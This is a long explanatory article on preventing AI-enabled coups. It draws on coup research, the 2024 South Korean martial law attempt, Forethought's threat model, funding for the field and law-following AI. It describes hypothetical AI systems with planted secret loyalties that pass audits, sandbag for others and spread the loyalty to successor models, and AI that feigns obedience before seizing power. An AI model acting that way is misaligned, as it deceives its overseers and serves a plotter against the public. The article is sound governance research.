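# Preventing AI-Enabled Coups: An Understaffed Area of AI Governance

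## What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in place of human supporters. No one has staged one. The main account of how it could happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Its central argument is that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them or stand aside, that those others sometimes refuse, and that sufficiently capable AI could do the work without them. Preventing such coups is part of AI governance, the study and practice of steering AI through law, company policy and public institutions, but researchers who take the danger seriously say very few people in the field work on it.

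### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive (the president, prime minister or other national leader). Fourteen earlier datasets had each defined the term differently. This definition excludes revolutions and foreign invasions, because they come from outside the state. It also excludes plots and rumors, which are not overt and which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Political pressure is usually legal, so a Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 was not staging a coup. A coup does not have to be violent. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, a threshold the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary".

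Coups in the broad sense are common. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies.

Powell and Thyne's definition leaves out a leader who overthrows the constitution from the top, and they dropped 52 such events from their data. Political scientists call this a self-coup, or *autogolpe*. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines it as a chief executive's attempt to keep or expand power by illegally obstructing or shutting down another branch of government, with force or the threat of it. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, when he closed the congress and the army ringed the building with tanks. The paper counts 31 self-coups since 1951, while *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) verifies 147 between 1950 and 2022.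 Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each counts as a self-coup.

Democratic backsliding is slower. An elected government wears down the institutions and norms that constrain it, often legally, by filling the courts with loyalists, passing laws that widen its own authority, or using a crisis to justify ruling by decree. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, from AXRP, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020, with no single moment when it changed. He calls the whole process an "executive coup" and treats the term as a synonym for self-coup. Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish backsliding from self-coups because backsliding mostly stays within the law. The distinction matters in practice because a soldier or machine that refuses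 illegal orders is an obstacle to a self-coup but may not hinder a president who changes the law first.

### When a seizure of power is illegitimate

A seizure of power usually counts as a coup only if it is illegal, so a lawful state of emergency is not a coup, even if it is unwise. This test is hardest to apply to emergency powers. In 1962 the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm won a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judged these moves constitutional, although they increased his power. Similarly, under the Cline Center definition quoted by Pion-Berlin and colleagues, a leader who assumes extraordinary powers commits a self-coup by going beyond the emergency measures that the constitution provides.

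South Korea shows how a lawful power can serve as cover. The country's law lets the president declare martial law and lets the National Assembly demand that it end. In 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, the president ignored the Assembly's demand. The Constitutional Court found that President Yoon Suk Yeol's December 2024 declaration of martial law lacked legal grounds and skipped required procedures, and that he had disregarded the Assembly's power to end it. The Korean case suggests that an emergency is legitimate if the facts the law requires are present, the leader follows the procedure, and whoever has the right to end the emergency remains free to do so. A leader who sends troops to stop the legislature from voting fails the last condition, even if the declaration itself followed the procedure.

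Still, "illegitimate" is a wider term than "illegal". Forethought concedes that some steps toward a coup, such as building a hidden allegiance into an AI system, might not break any current law. A seizure of power is therefore illegitimate if someone takes or keeps power by breaking the rules on how office is won and limited, or by disabling the people and bodies that those rules entitle to say no. The second condition is open to dispute, because governments reform courts for good reasons and bad ones, and no definition will settle in advance which reforms are illegitimate.

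### Why plotters have needed other people

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of attempts fail. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what everyone else does, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers do not want to fire on their own army or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

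Suppose a colonel prefers the government to the plotters. With invented numbers, say he values being on the government's side at 2 if it wins, being on the plotters' side at 1 if they win, and being on the losing side at 0. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, joining them is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*), so he does better by joining if *p* is above two-thirds. The plotters can therefore recruit him without changing his preference, by convincing him that they are likely enough to win.

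That is why plotters seize the radio station. If they calmly announce that the army has taken over, with tanks outside a few ministries to make the claim credible and no one on the air to deny it, the claim can become true because officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. In the AXRP interview, Davidson retells another of the book's examples, in which the plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has already agreed, and nobody objects. By this logic, a tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest never find out that they all oppose the coup.

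Beth Rabinowitz, a scholar of African coups, doubts that the message matters so much. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 but still failed. In one of Singh's own cases, in Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the messaging until loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Perhaps loyalty comes first and the broadcast only works on soldiers who are already wavering. On either view, the outcome depends on choices that many soldiers make for themselves.

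Self-coups show the same pattern. Pion-Berlin and colleagues examined nine of them in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The presidents who shut down another branch of government, in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, had the army's support. Those who failed lacked it, except in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele marched into the legislature with soldiers but backed down a few days later when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

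### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Yoon's attempt provides the best recent record of how people inside a coup make such choices. He declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) documents the resistance within the military. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace, refused clearance to the helicopters at 22:46 and refused three times in all because the crews would not clearly state their purpose, delaying them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring out the lawmakers, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. When a commander ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. At 01:02, all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to lift martial law. Yoon gave way on television at roughly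 04:30, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

The most senior officer to refuse was Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, though his role is less clear-cut. Kwak sent special forces to parliament as ordered but, by his own account in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), defied a further order from the defense minister to drag the lawmakers out. He said the order was clearly illegal and that the people who carried it out would answer for it later, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). Prosecutors still arrested him for sending the troops, Fortune (2024) reported. He later testified that Yoon had personally given him the order by telephone, according to The Korea Times (2025). Yoon denied this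 before the Constitutional Court, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025).

Refusals within the army only partly explain why the attempt failed. GIGA (2025), a study from a Hamburg research institute, stresses that significant parts of the deployed forces complied, that troops took the election commission's buildings, and that Yoon had spent years placing loyalists, some from his old high school, in key security posts. It gives most of the credit to the opposition and to the civilians who physically blocked the soldiers, and it warns that a more competent attempt might have worked. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reported in July that a seven-year sentence had become final, while Yoon's appeal against a life sentence for rebellion was still pending.

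The refusals were partial, and some were little more than stalling, but they mattered because the Assembly needed only a few hours. If the airspace desk had been software that cleared any flight bearing the president's authority, there might have been no delay at 22:46. Kwak's stated reason was that he expected to answer for an illegal act, which would not deter a machine because it can't be put on trial.

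### The threat model of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar

Forethought assumes AI systems much more capable than any that existed in April 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyberattack. They would run in millions of copies and could control robots able to replace soldiers. Three terms recur in the argument. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a document developers use in training that states how their AI should behave.

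The first danger is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that obey one person or small group above the law and everyone else. A dictator today still needs the cooperation of enough soldiers, officials and workers. Replacing these people with obedient machines would remove that need. Davidson and his colleagues do not think that AI will be slavish by default, and they expect public pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in the military, but they worry that this pressure will fail. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems and the authority to demand them. In a war scare, they may deploy systems before anyone has examined them properly. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when legitimate authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody notices until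 the two conflict that the robots were never told which comes first.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to advance a particular actor's interests. Like a spy, the system does its job and passes its tests while it waits to act. Forethought describes this as hard to achieve in a prominent model with the technology of early 2025, because it took many technically skilled people and the resulting deception was crude. The worry is that once AI does most AI research, a company head could order the research systems to make the next model secretly loyal without any human colleague knowing. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and this would repeat until a later model was used inside a government or an army. When a military inspects a model it is buying, the original tampering may have happened several generations earlier.

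Both of these dangers are small unless institutions give AI important roles, but exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable systems, is dangerous even without that. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers may fall because costs rise, the first developer to automate its own research pulls far ahead, or a government merges the projects. Within each developer, fewer people may have full access to the best models, because dangerous capabilities invite restrictions that a chief executive or a president can avoid, and because AI will have replaced the researchers who now need access. Someone with exclusive access could use many superhuman AI strategists to plan a political campaign, break into military systems, or design and build weapons in secret.

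The three dangers reinforce one another. AI research systems that openly obey a company's head are well suited to planting secret loyalties in later models. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI can use it to plan how to get obedient systems into the army, and an executive can use it to hide a loyalty so that outside auditors can't find it. A secretly loyal model can also create exclusive access, by working at full strength for the person it secretly serves and underperforming for everyone else. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2030, in which the head of a merged American AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into every later model. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, he orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

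Forethought names company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people who might attempt an AI-enabled coup. A company leader controls the training process, and so has the best chance of planting a secret loyalty in an AI system or building an industrial base that can produce drones. A head of state lawfully commands the armed forces, so a demand for obedient military AI would sound reasonable. A head of state could also pursue gradual democratic backsliding, using AI to staff selective prosecutions and mass surveillance that no government could afford to run with human officials. Senior officers control military force directly. In the scenario for military officials, a handful of officers hack the AI adviser their whole army relies on, and every copy tells every commander at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over.

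That last scenario is a new form of Singh's radio station, and it shows that AI could affect the coordination game in two ways. It could create a false common belief among human soldiers, or it could replace the soldiers with machines. It need not replace all of them. Machines that do nothing when a situation is confused would help whoever moves first, and Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for a tenth of a force to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other nine-tenths were machines that did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

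All of this rests on argument and hypothetical scenarios, and some parts are stronger than others. The secret-loyalty route is demanding because the tampering has to survive several rounds of retraining, every audit and the arrival of rival companies' models. The route open to a head of state requires only an automated force and a decision that the force should obey its commander-in-chief. Davidson notes that this decision might be entirely legal under current law.

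### Slow concentration and AI takeover

A power grab is any deliberate and illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of power over a state, company or other institution. A coup is one kind of power grab. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also describes two other ways AI could concentrate power. The first is economic, since governments would lose a selfish reason to care what citizens want if automation made most people's labor worthless and taxes on AI companies funded the state. The second is that people could become less able to understand what is happening and act together. Either could happen without anyone planning it or even wanting the result.

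A power grab differs from this kind of drift because someone is trying to escape the checks on their power. Speed doesn't distinguish them, since democratic backsliding can take ten years and be deliberate throughout, while an economy could in principle change quickly without anyone directing it. The distinction affects the remedy, because laws against conspirators and AI systems that refuse illegal orders do little against a change in who earns the world's income. The two can also overlap, since great wealth makes a power grab easier and a successful one enriches whoever carried it out.

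In an AI takeover, unlike in an AI-enabled coup, the AI system itself seizes control, in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Solving misalignment would not remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that does exactly what it is told may be taking its orders from a plotter. A coup is also possible with misaligned AI. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be obedient, and who rules until the systems take power for themselves.

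### Extreme power concentration

Coups and slow drift can both lead to extreme power concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a three-part definition of this outcome: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

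Power can come from better models, from control of hardware (Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026) or from another asset that AI multiplies, such as a security service. People may be disempowered politically, economically, militarily or in what they are able to know. For entrenchment, Stead and Hobbs ask whether AI would remove each of the threats that have brought rulers down in the past, such as deserting allies, dependence on the cooperation of workers and soldiers, rival countries, and old age.

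If the officers with the hacked adviser seized a country of forty million people that had no frontier developer of its own, that would be an AI-enabled coup but not extreme power concentration. It would meet the first part of the definition, since the officers won by controlling an AI system. The second part is doubtful. The officers would have disempowered most of their own citizens, but Stead and Hobbs write elsewhere in the piece of global disempowerment, and forty million people fall far short of that. The coup would not meet the third part, because the army would still be made up of human beings, who may turn on the junta when they learn that its support was fake, and the foreign company that supplies the AI could cut off access.

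The answer would probably be different if the same coup happened in the country that leads in AI and the junta replaced its soldiers with loyal machines. Forethought thinks the winners there could go on to dominate the rest of the world. A company could also meet the definition without a coup, by legally coming to own most of what the world produces.

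## The claim that almost no one works on preventing it

Researchers and funders who worry about AI-enabled coups usually say that almost nobody is trying to prevent them. In late 2026, this is probably still true of people who work explicitly and full time on such coups. It is less true of funding, because several funders have opened calls for proposals since 2025. It is false if it includes people who work on the surveillance, weapons and market power that a plotter would exploit. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these claims.

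### What people have said, and when

When Forethought published its report on 15 April 2025, Davidson described AI-enabled coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover but "much more neglected". He gave no headcount, but that September 80,000 Hours wrote in its profile of extreme power concentration that it knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations who were working to reduce the risk, and fewer who did so full time. That count includes people working on economic and other routes to concentrated power as well as coups, so the number working on coups was presumably smaller.

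More statements followed in 2026. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post about the use of AI in armies, intelligence services and police forces, rates the danger about as important as misalignment and says "way fewer people" are working on it. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, in its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, called the field nascent and said that not enough people work on it directly. A researcher at EuroSafeAI, a small group that studies the problem, gave the lowest figure, perhaps a dozen people working full-time, and said that most of the work happens at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself.

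Everyone in this list wants the field to grow. Rose Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, so those two statements are not independent, and 80,000 Hours invites readers to volunteer through Forethought's form. Longview was looking for applicants, and the EuroSafeAI researcher was looking for collaborators. The figures may still be right. People in a field of a few dozen tend to know one another, and 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. If the figures are wrong, it is probably because insiders missed people who do relevant work under another name.

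Even the insiders' lists of organizations hardly overlap. 80,000 Hours names six that have researched the problem or shown interest in it: Forethought, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. The EuroSafeAI researcher names three, and only Forethought is on both lists. Neither list includes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Dave Banerjee's job is to reduce risks from extreme concentration of power, according to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training program. That makes nine organizations, several of which mainly do other things. The number of people working on the problem therefore depends on whether one counts, for example, an AI safety laboratory that once wrote a paper on hidden loyalties.

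### Four meanings of "neglected"

80,000 Hours compares problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are. Neglectedness matters because the first people to take up a problem can choose the most useful work, so each later person usually adds less. But "neglected" has at least four meanings in this debate, and the evidence that the problem is neglected differs for each.

The simplest version of the claim is that few people work on the problem. One estimate is a few dozen people and another is a dozen full-time workers, and both come from memory rather than surveys. They are still the best evidence there is, and they roughly agree once part-time workers are excluded from the larger figure.

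80,000 Hours also claimed that work on the problem is short of money. In September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it added that more money was available privately. Funding is a separate matter from headcount, since a field can be short of money but not of qualified applicants, or the reverse.

Davidson's comparison with AI takeover is about effort relative to importance, so it depends on a judgment about how likely and how bad a coup would be, which a headcount cannot settle. If such coups were very unlikely, three dozen people might already be enough. Forethought's 2026 post presents the comparison with misalignment as a personal impression, which fairly describes the evidence for it.

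Finally, the claim may mean that nobody is responsible for a particular task. This can happen even in a crowded field, since a thousand specialists in military AI might all leave the same question to someone else. Forethought's 2026 post supports this meaning most strongly because it goes through the work item by item. Longview's call supports a version of it too. Longview writes that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities, but it wants those communities to study what happens if AI continues to improve quickly, a question they mostly leave alone.

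Autonomous weapons are a good example. Longview wants research on much more autonomous forces commanded by a shrinking number of people. It says it is less interested in today's debates about human control over weapons, compliance with the laws of war, the spread of weapons to armed groups and the escalation of crises. Those debates are a large part of what specialists in military AI now do. Requiring a human to approve each strike may prevent a mistaken attack on a hospital, but it does little against a coup if the plotter is the one approving the strikes.

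### Counting the people again

The size of the field therefore depends on how much of the work in these neighboring areas is counted. An example shows how much the estimate can vary. If 1,000 people work on AI safety and governance as a whole, and the 80,000 Hours figure is taken as three dozen, those three dozen make up 3.6 percent of the workforce, and the dozen full-timers 1.2 percent. The 1,000 is an invented round number, as are the other quantities below.

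Some people outside that workforce study or campaign on government surveillance (say 300), military AI (200) and antitrust in the technology industry (200). Most of their work has little to do with coups, so counting all of them would be too generous. It would raise the total from 36 to 736, and the field would no longer look small. If a tenth of the surveillance work, a fifth of the military work and a twentieth of the antitrust work would make a coup harder, they add the equivalent of 30, 40 and 10 people, for a total of 116.

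Some work on other problems deserves partial credit for helping to prevent AI-enabled coups. A law that stops agencies from buying personal data in bulk makes it harder to identify a president's opponents, even if its drafters never considered coups. A successful antitrust case against a merger between two frontier developers would leave more companies with the best systems. Established institutions also study the politics of AI at length. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein et al., 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, and how it helps activists organize against them. This is research on AI and political power, but it doesn't show that anyone at Carnegie is working on specific safeguards against coups, such as rules for what military robots should do when the president and the legislature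 give them opposite orders.

The choice of boundary matters most for Davidson's argument from neglect. He has argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the case for working on AI-enabled coups would be strong because so few people do. To quantify this, suppose that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, a common simplification in such comparisons. One more person then adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number already working on it. If *C* people work on coups and *T* on AI takeover, and coups matter *w* times as much, then an extra person on coups is worth *w* × *T*/*C* times an extra person on AI takeover. In the table, *w* is one-tenth and *T* is 1,000, which counts everyone in AI safety and governance as working on AI takeover.

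| Who counts as working on coups | *C* | *T*/*C* | Value of one more person, relative to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialists | 12 | 83 | 8.3 |
| The few dozen | 36 | 28 | 2.8 |
| The few dozen plus neighbors, in part | 116 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| The few dozen plus all neighbors, in full | 736 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

Davidson's argument that an extra person does more good working on coups than on AI takeover holds with either of the insiders' counts. It narrowly fails if the neighbors get partial credit, and fails badly if they get full credit. If the two dangers are equally important, every figure in the last column is ten times larger and exceeds 1, so how to count the neighbors matters only to people who think coups are much less important than AI takeover.

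The example's value for *T* could be too high or too low. Many people in AI safety and governance do not work on AI takeover, and if only half of them did, every figure in the last column would fall by half. But if surveillance lawyers count as working to prevent coups, computer security engineers should count as working to prevent AI takeover, which would raise *T*, perhaps by a great deal. The logarithm is also doubtful for very small fields, where the second and third researchers may achieve more than the first because they have someone to argue with. Finally, the formula assumes that work on coups does not change the danger of AI takeover, which will be true of only some measures.

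Partial credit seems the fairest rule for counting. Under that rule, three dozen is too low for the work that helps, but about right for the number of people who would notice a flaw in a proposal to prevent coups.

### Where the money has gone

80,000 Hours was almost certainly referring to a public funding round that opened in 2024. In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million, partly to find out who was working on the problem. It later funded 13 projects.

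Very little of this money funded work on coups. The institute's suggested topics ranged from publicly controlled AI to income redistribution, but didn't include coups or armed forces. It describes nine projects without mentioning coups. Two fund journalism about the influence of AI developers. Others deal with safeguards for openly available models, defenses against manipulation on social media, and how American agencies should weigh national security in antitrust decisions about AI. Three are more closely related to coups: an index of the risk that AI will help make governments more authoritarian, including in mature democracies; a review that brings together research on mass surveillance, terrorism and emergency powers; and an attempt by Formation Research to forecast how a power structure could become locked in for a long time.

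One award was much larger than the $100,000 to $500,000 that the institute had told applicants to expect. Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* records a recommended grant of $1,661,750 for a prototype that would let news organizations and other data owners keep control of their material and charge for each query. That is at least two-fifths of the program's funding. If the program spent its full $4 million, the other 12 projects received an average of about $195,000 each. The OpenMined project may well loosen AI companies' hold over data, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a general or a chief executive could seize a state. So the $4 million that 80,000 Hours cited is more than had gone to preventing coups.

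Longview's call, which closed on 2 July 2026, was much closer to the subject. About half of its twelve areas concern routes to a coup or defenses against one: secret loyalties, the policies of frontier developers, AI that follows the law, oversight of AI in government, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The others are broader and include taxation after mass automation, tools that help citizens deliberate, and building data centers in democracies. Longview expected to pay $100,000 to $2 million a year for a typical project lasting six to 18 months, with larger renewals for successful ones. It excluded partisan proposals and anything aimed at influencing elections.

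If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, a single grant at the top of Longview's range would pay for ten people, nearly doubling a full-time workforce of a dozen. The call did not give a total budget, and Longview does not appear to have announced any awards or new teams by early December 2026. Any effect may take a while to show, since a group that wins a grant in the autumn still has to hire.

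Longview also offered to pay individuals, typically for about three months, to move into the field. It hoped to attract people including law professors who want time away from teaching, former military and intelligence officers, legislative staff and investigative journalists. The choice suggests that Longview thinks the neighbors in the counting example already have the relevant skills, but that it lacks people who will apply them to this problem. Forethought had made a similar offer on a smaller scale. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February 2026, offered funding, introductions to experts and help setting up projects, even to people with no relevant expertise and no particular plan.

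Forethought's post on government deployment points readers to another call, from "EIP", but doesn't spell out the name. This is most likely the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors. Tyler John, the project's senior AI program officer, manages a fund that fits the description. According to the project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, the fund gives to five areas, one of which is avoiding the concentration of power through audits of AI models, human oversight of advanced AI, AI for social coordination and the design of economic mechanisms. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $400,000 over two years to the project for its research, outreach and advice to donors on AI governance.

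Larger sums are available for related work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million, with a deadline of 23 October 2026, for projects that would help countries other than the United States and China to influence AI. Spreading influence among more democracies could reduce the power of any one government or company, but the call is not about coups. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* seeks ways for AI systems and people to coordinate without giving all power to one model, laboratory or government. Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* records $367,500 for the AI Now Institute, for a year of research on unaccountable and concentrated power in the technology industry. A count by 80,000 Hours would not include grants like Ford's, though AI Now studies the power of the companies that Forethought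 worries about.

AI governance as a whole seems to be shorter of organizations than of funds. In its *Request for Proposals*, a general call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected its giving in this area to keep growing during the year. It was also moving staff away from open calls and toward finding important gaps itself. The research institute GovAI says in *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, an advertisement for people who want to start new projects, that there is more important work than there are organizations to do it, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever before. GovAI is trying to recruit people and is describing AI governance in general, so this is only indirect evidence about coups. Still, the situation in late 2026 differs from the one 80,000 Hours described a year earlier. Someone with a good plan for preventing AI-enabled coups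 now has several places to send it, and people with such plans are harder to find. The reasons established groups have not supplied them have more to do with those groups' incentives and habits than with the number of open calls.

### Tasks with and without an owner

The claim of neglect is true of some jobs but not others, and headcounts and budgets reveal little about which jobs are getting done. Forethought's post on government deployment calls for an organization to track how the American government uses AI. It would monitor executive orders, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to reclassify documents, file systematic freedom-of-information requests, and publish its findings. Watchdogs and civil-liberties groups already do some of this, as the post supposes. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), last updated on 18 August, catalogues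 where the federal executive branch is using AI, particularly where it replaces federal workers or weakens transparency and due process.

Those concerns are close to Forethought's own. Its argument about coups centers on the replacement of officials who might refuse an order, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that follows the executive branch, came to the same subject independently. The project's tracker can help prevent coups even if nobody there describes the work that way, but a count of people who say they work on coup prevention would miss the people who work on the tracker.

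People are also already working on tools that help citizens check facts and communicate privately. The same post describes an active group of funders and builders and urges newcomers to join them rather than start from scratch. The author is less sure that such tools would ultimately matter much, and says they would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons.

No one appears to be working on other items on the list. Forethought wants somebody to organize machine-learning researchers at the leading companies into a coalition whose members would each pledge not to work on certain uses of AI. The model is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project contributors founded in 1945 and which supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Forethought also says that current tests of whether a model is lawful, honest and hard to manipulate are inadequate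 for systems that governments will use. A few dozen people could not cover all of this even working full-time, since the list also includes drafting amendments to annual defense bills, training judges and building audit software that can work with classified material.

One of the plans still missing is for a government-led AI project that would divide control among several bodies, require outside audits and expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Forethought is still asking for someone to write this plan. A government-led project would probably begin in a crisis, when officials use whatever design already exists.

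## What AI systems should do when ordered to help someone seize power

No one has yet taken responsibility for writing down what an AI system inside a government should do when someone with real authority orders it to help overthrow that government. The most natural answer is that the system should keep the duties of the person it replaced. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief, and civil servants may refuse them, though the extent of their right is unclear. On this view, anyone who automates the airspace desk in Seoul should ensure that the system can withhold clearance, as the colonel could.

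Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter develop this answer into a legal proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents, meaning systems that can do a skilled person's computer work, to serve their principals loyally but refuse orders that would break a defined body of law. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", a loyal system that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. In their fictional example, set in 2032, an American president who is trailing in the polls secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. She needs no other person's cooperation, because the agents themselves take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

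### The case for law-following AI

The first premise is that a perfectly obedient AI system will commit a crime if its principal orders one. Such a henchman would still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only because getting caught would hurt its principal. It would also have no reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence.

The second premise is that a machine can have legal duties and act on them. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe and his co-authors would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks in existing law, including Spain's, for precedents for this status. Many crimes require intent or knowledge,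 and it is disputed whether a machine can have either. One way around this is to define the machine's duty by its conduct, regardless of its mental state. An agent would then comply with a law against deceptive selling if it never made false statements to get someone's property.

Third, law is a better constraint than values chosen by a company. Elected legislatures make it, lawyers broadly agree on where to find it, and courts exist to settle what it means. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places the proposal in a wider field that also borrows methods of legal interpretation and structures such as agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It describes compliance with law as a minimum for good behavior, which leaves room for other constraints.

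The proposal gives priority to core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) rather than requiring AI systems to obey every law. O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure about other laws. They are most confident about applying the requirement to government systems, especially in the military, intelligence, police and prisons, and are undecided about private users' systems. They would also let a system take some legal risk, because lawful conduct often involves uncertainty and people sometimes have to test a law to change it.

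A harder question is how the system should decide what is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide. It would then have to ignore some things that affect the outcome, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. But this method fails for the many rules on the executive branch that are unlikely ever to reach a court, which may include some of the rules that matter most in a constitutional crisis.

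The last premise is that punishing the human operator afterwards is not enough. Investigators may not detect the offense or be able to prove what caused the harm. In government, officials often have immunity, the state may pay their damages, and a president can pardon them. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a prisoner who goes blind because a warden withholds his medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay, but if the warden were an AI, he might have nobody to sue. This weakness is much worse in a coup. Yoon faced trial because his attempt failed, but a plotter who succeeds can choose the prosecutors.

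They therefore want agents to pass a test of whether they follow the law before they receive sensitive government jobs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call for the same requirement in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Congress could enforce it by voiding official acts by untested agents, although that would do little against an agent that had already seized the seat of government.

### Four hard cases

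Suppose a president orders troops to a legislature, and his lawyers say the order is valid, but a court would probably strike it down. Let *p* be the probability that the order is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and *D* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a disputed tariff that can be refunded later, an AI system should refuse only when the order is more likely unlawful than lawful. If wrongly sending troops does 19 times as much harm as wrongly holding them back, it should refuse when the probability that the order is unlawful is above 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI systems shouldn't require the same legal certainty for every order.

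A system can also ask questions before it decides. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification. Colonel Kim did roughly this when the helicopter crews would not state their purpose. The lawyers' opinion is harder to deal with. In the United States, the president and his legal office can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to disregard one. If Congress could not, a president could make AI agents treat almost any order as valid by having a lawyer sign a memo.

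The second case is an order that is plainly lawful but concentrates power. Davidson observed that current law might allow a president to direct the army to buy only robots that treat him as the final authority. A law-following system would help carry out such an order. It might even be good at finding such orders, since it may pursue its principal's goals only by legal means and so has a strong incentive to look for gaps in the law. Legislators can close gaps once they know about them, but a plotter may need only one. Forethought suggests a further minimal rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, and concedes that assessing this would be difficult. Such a rule would prohibit some lawful power grabs, but it would require the AI to judge legitimacy as well as legality.

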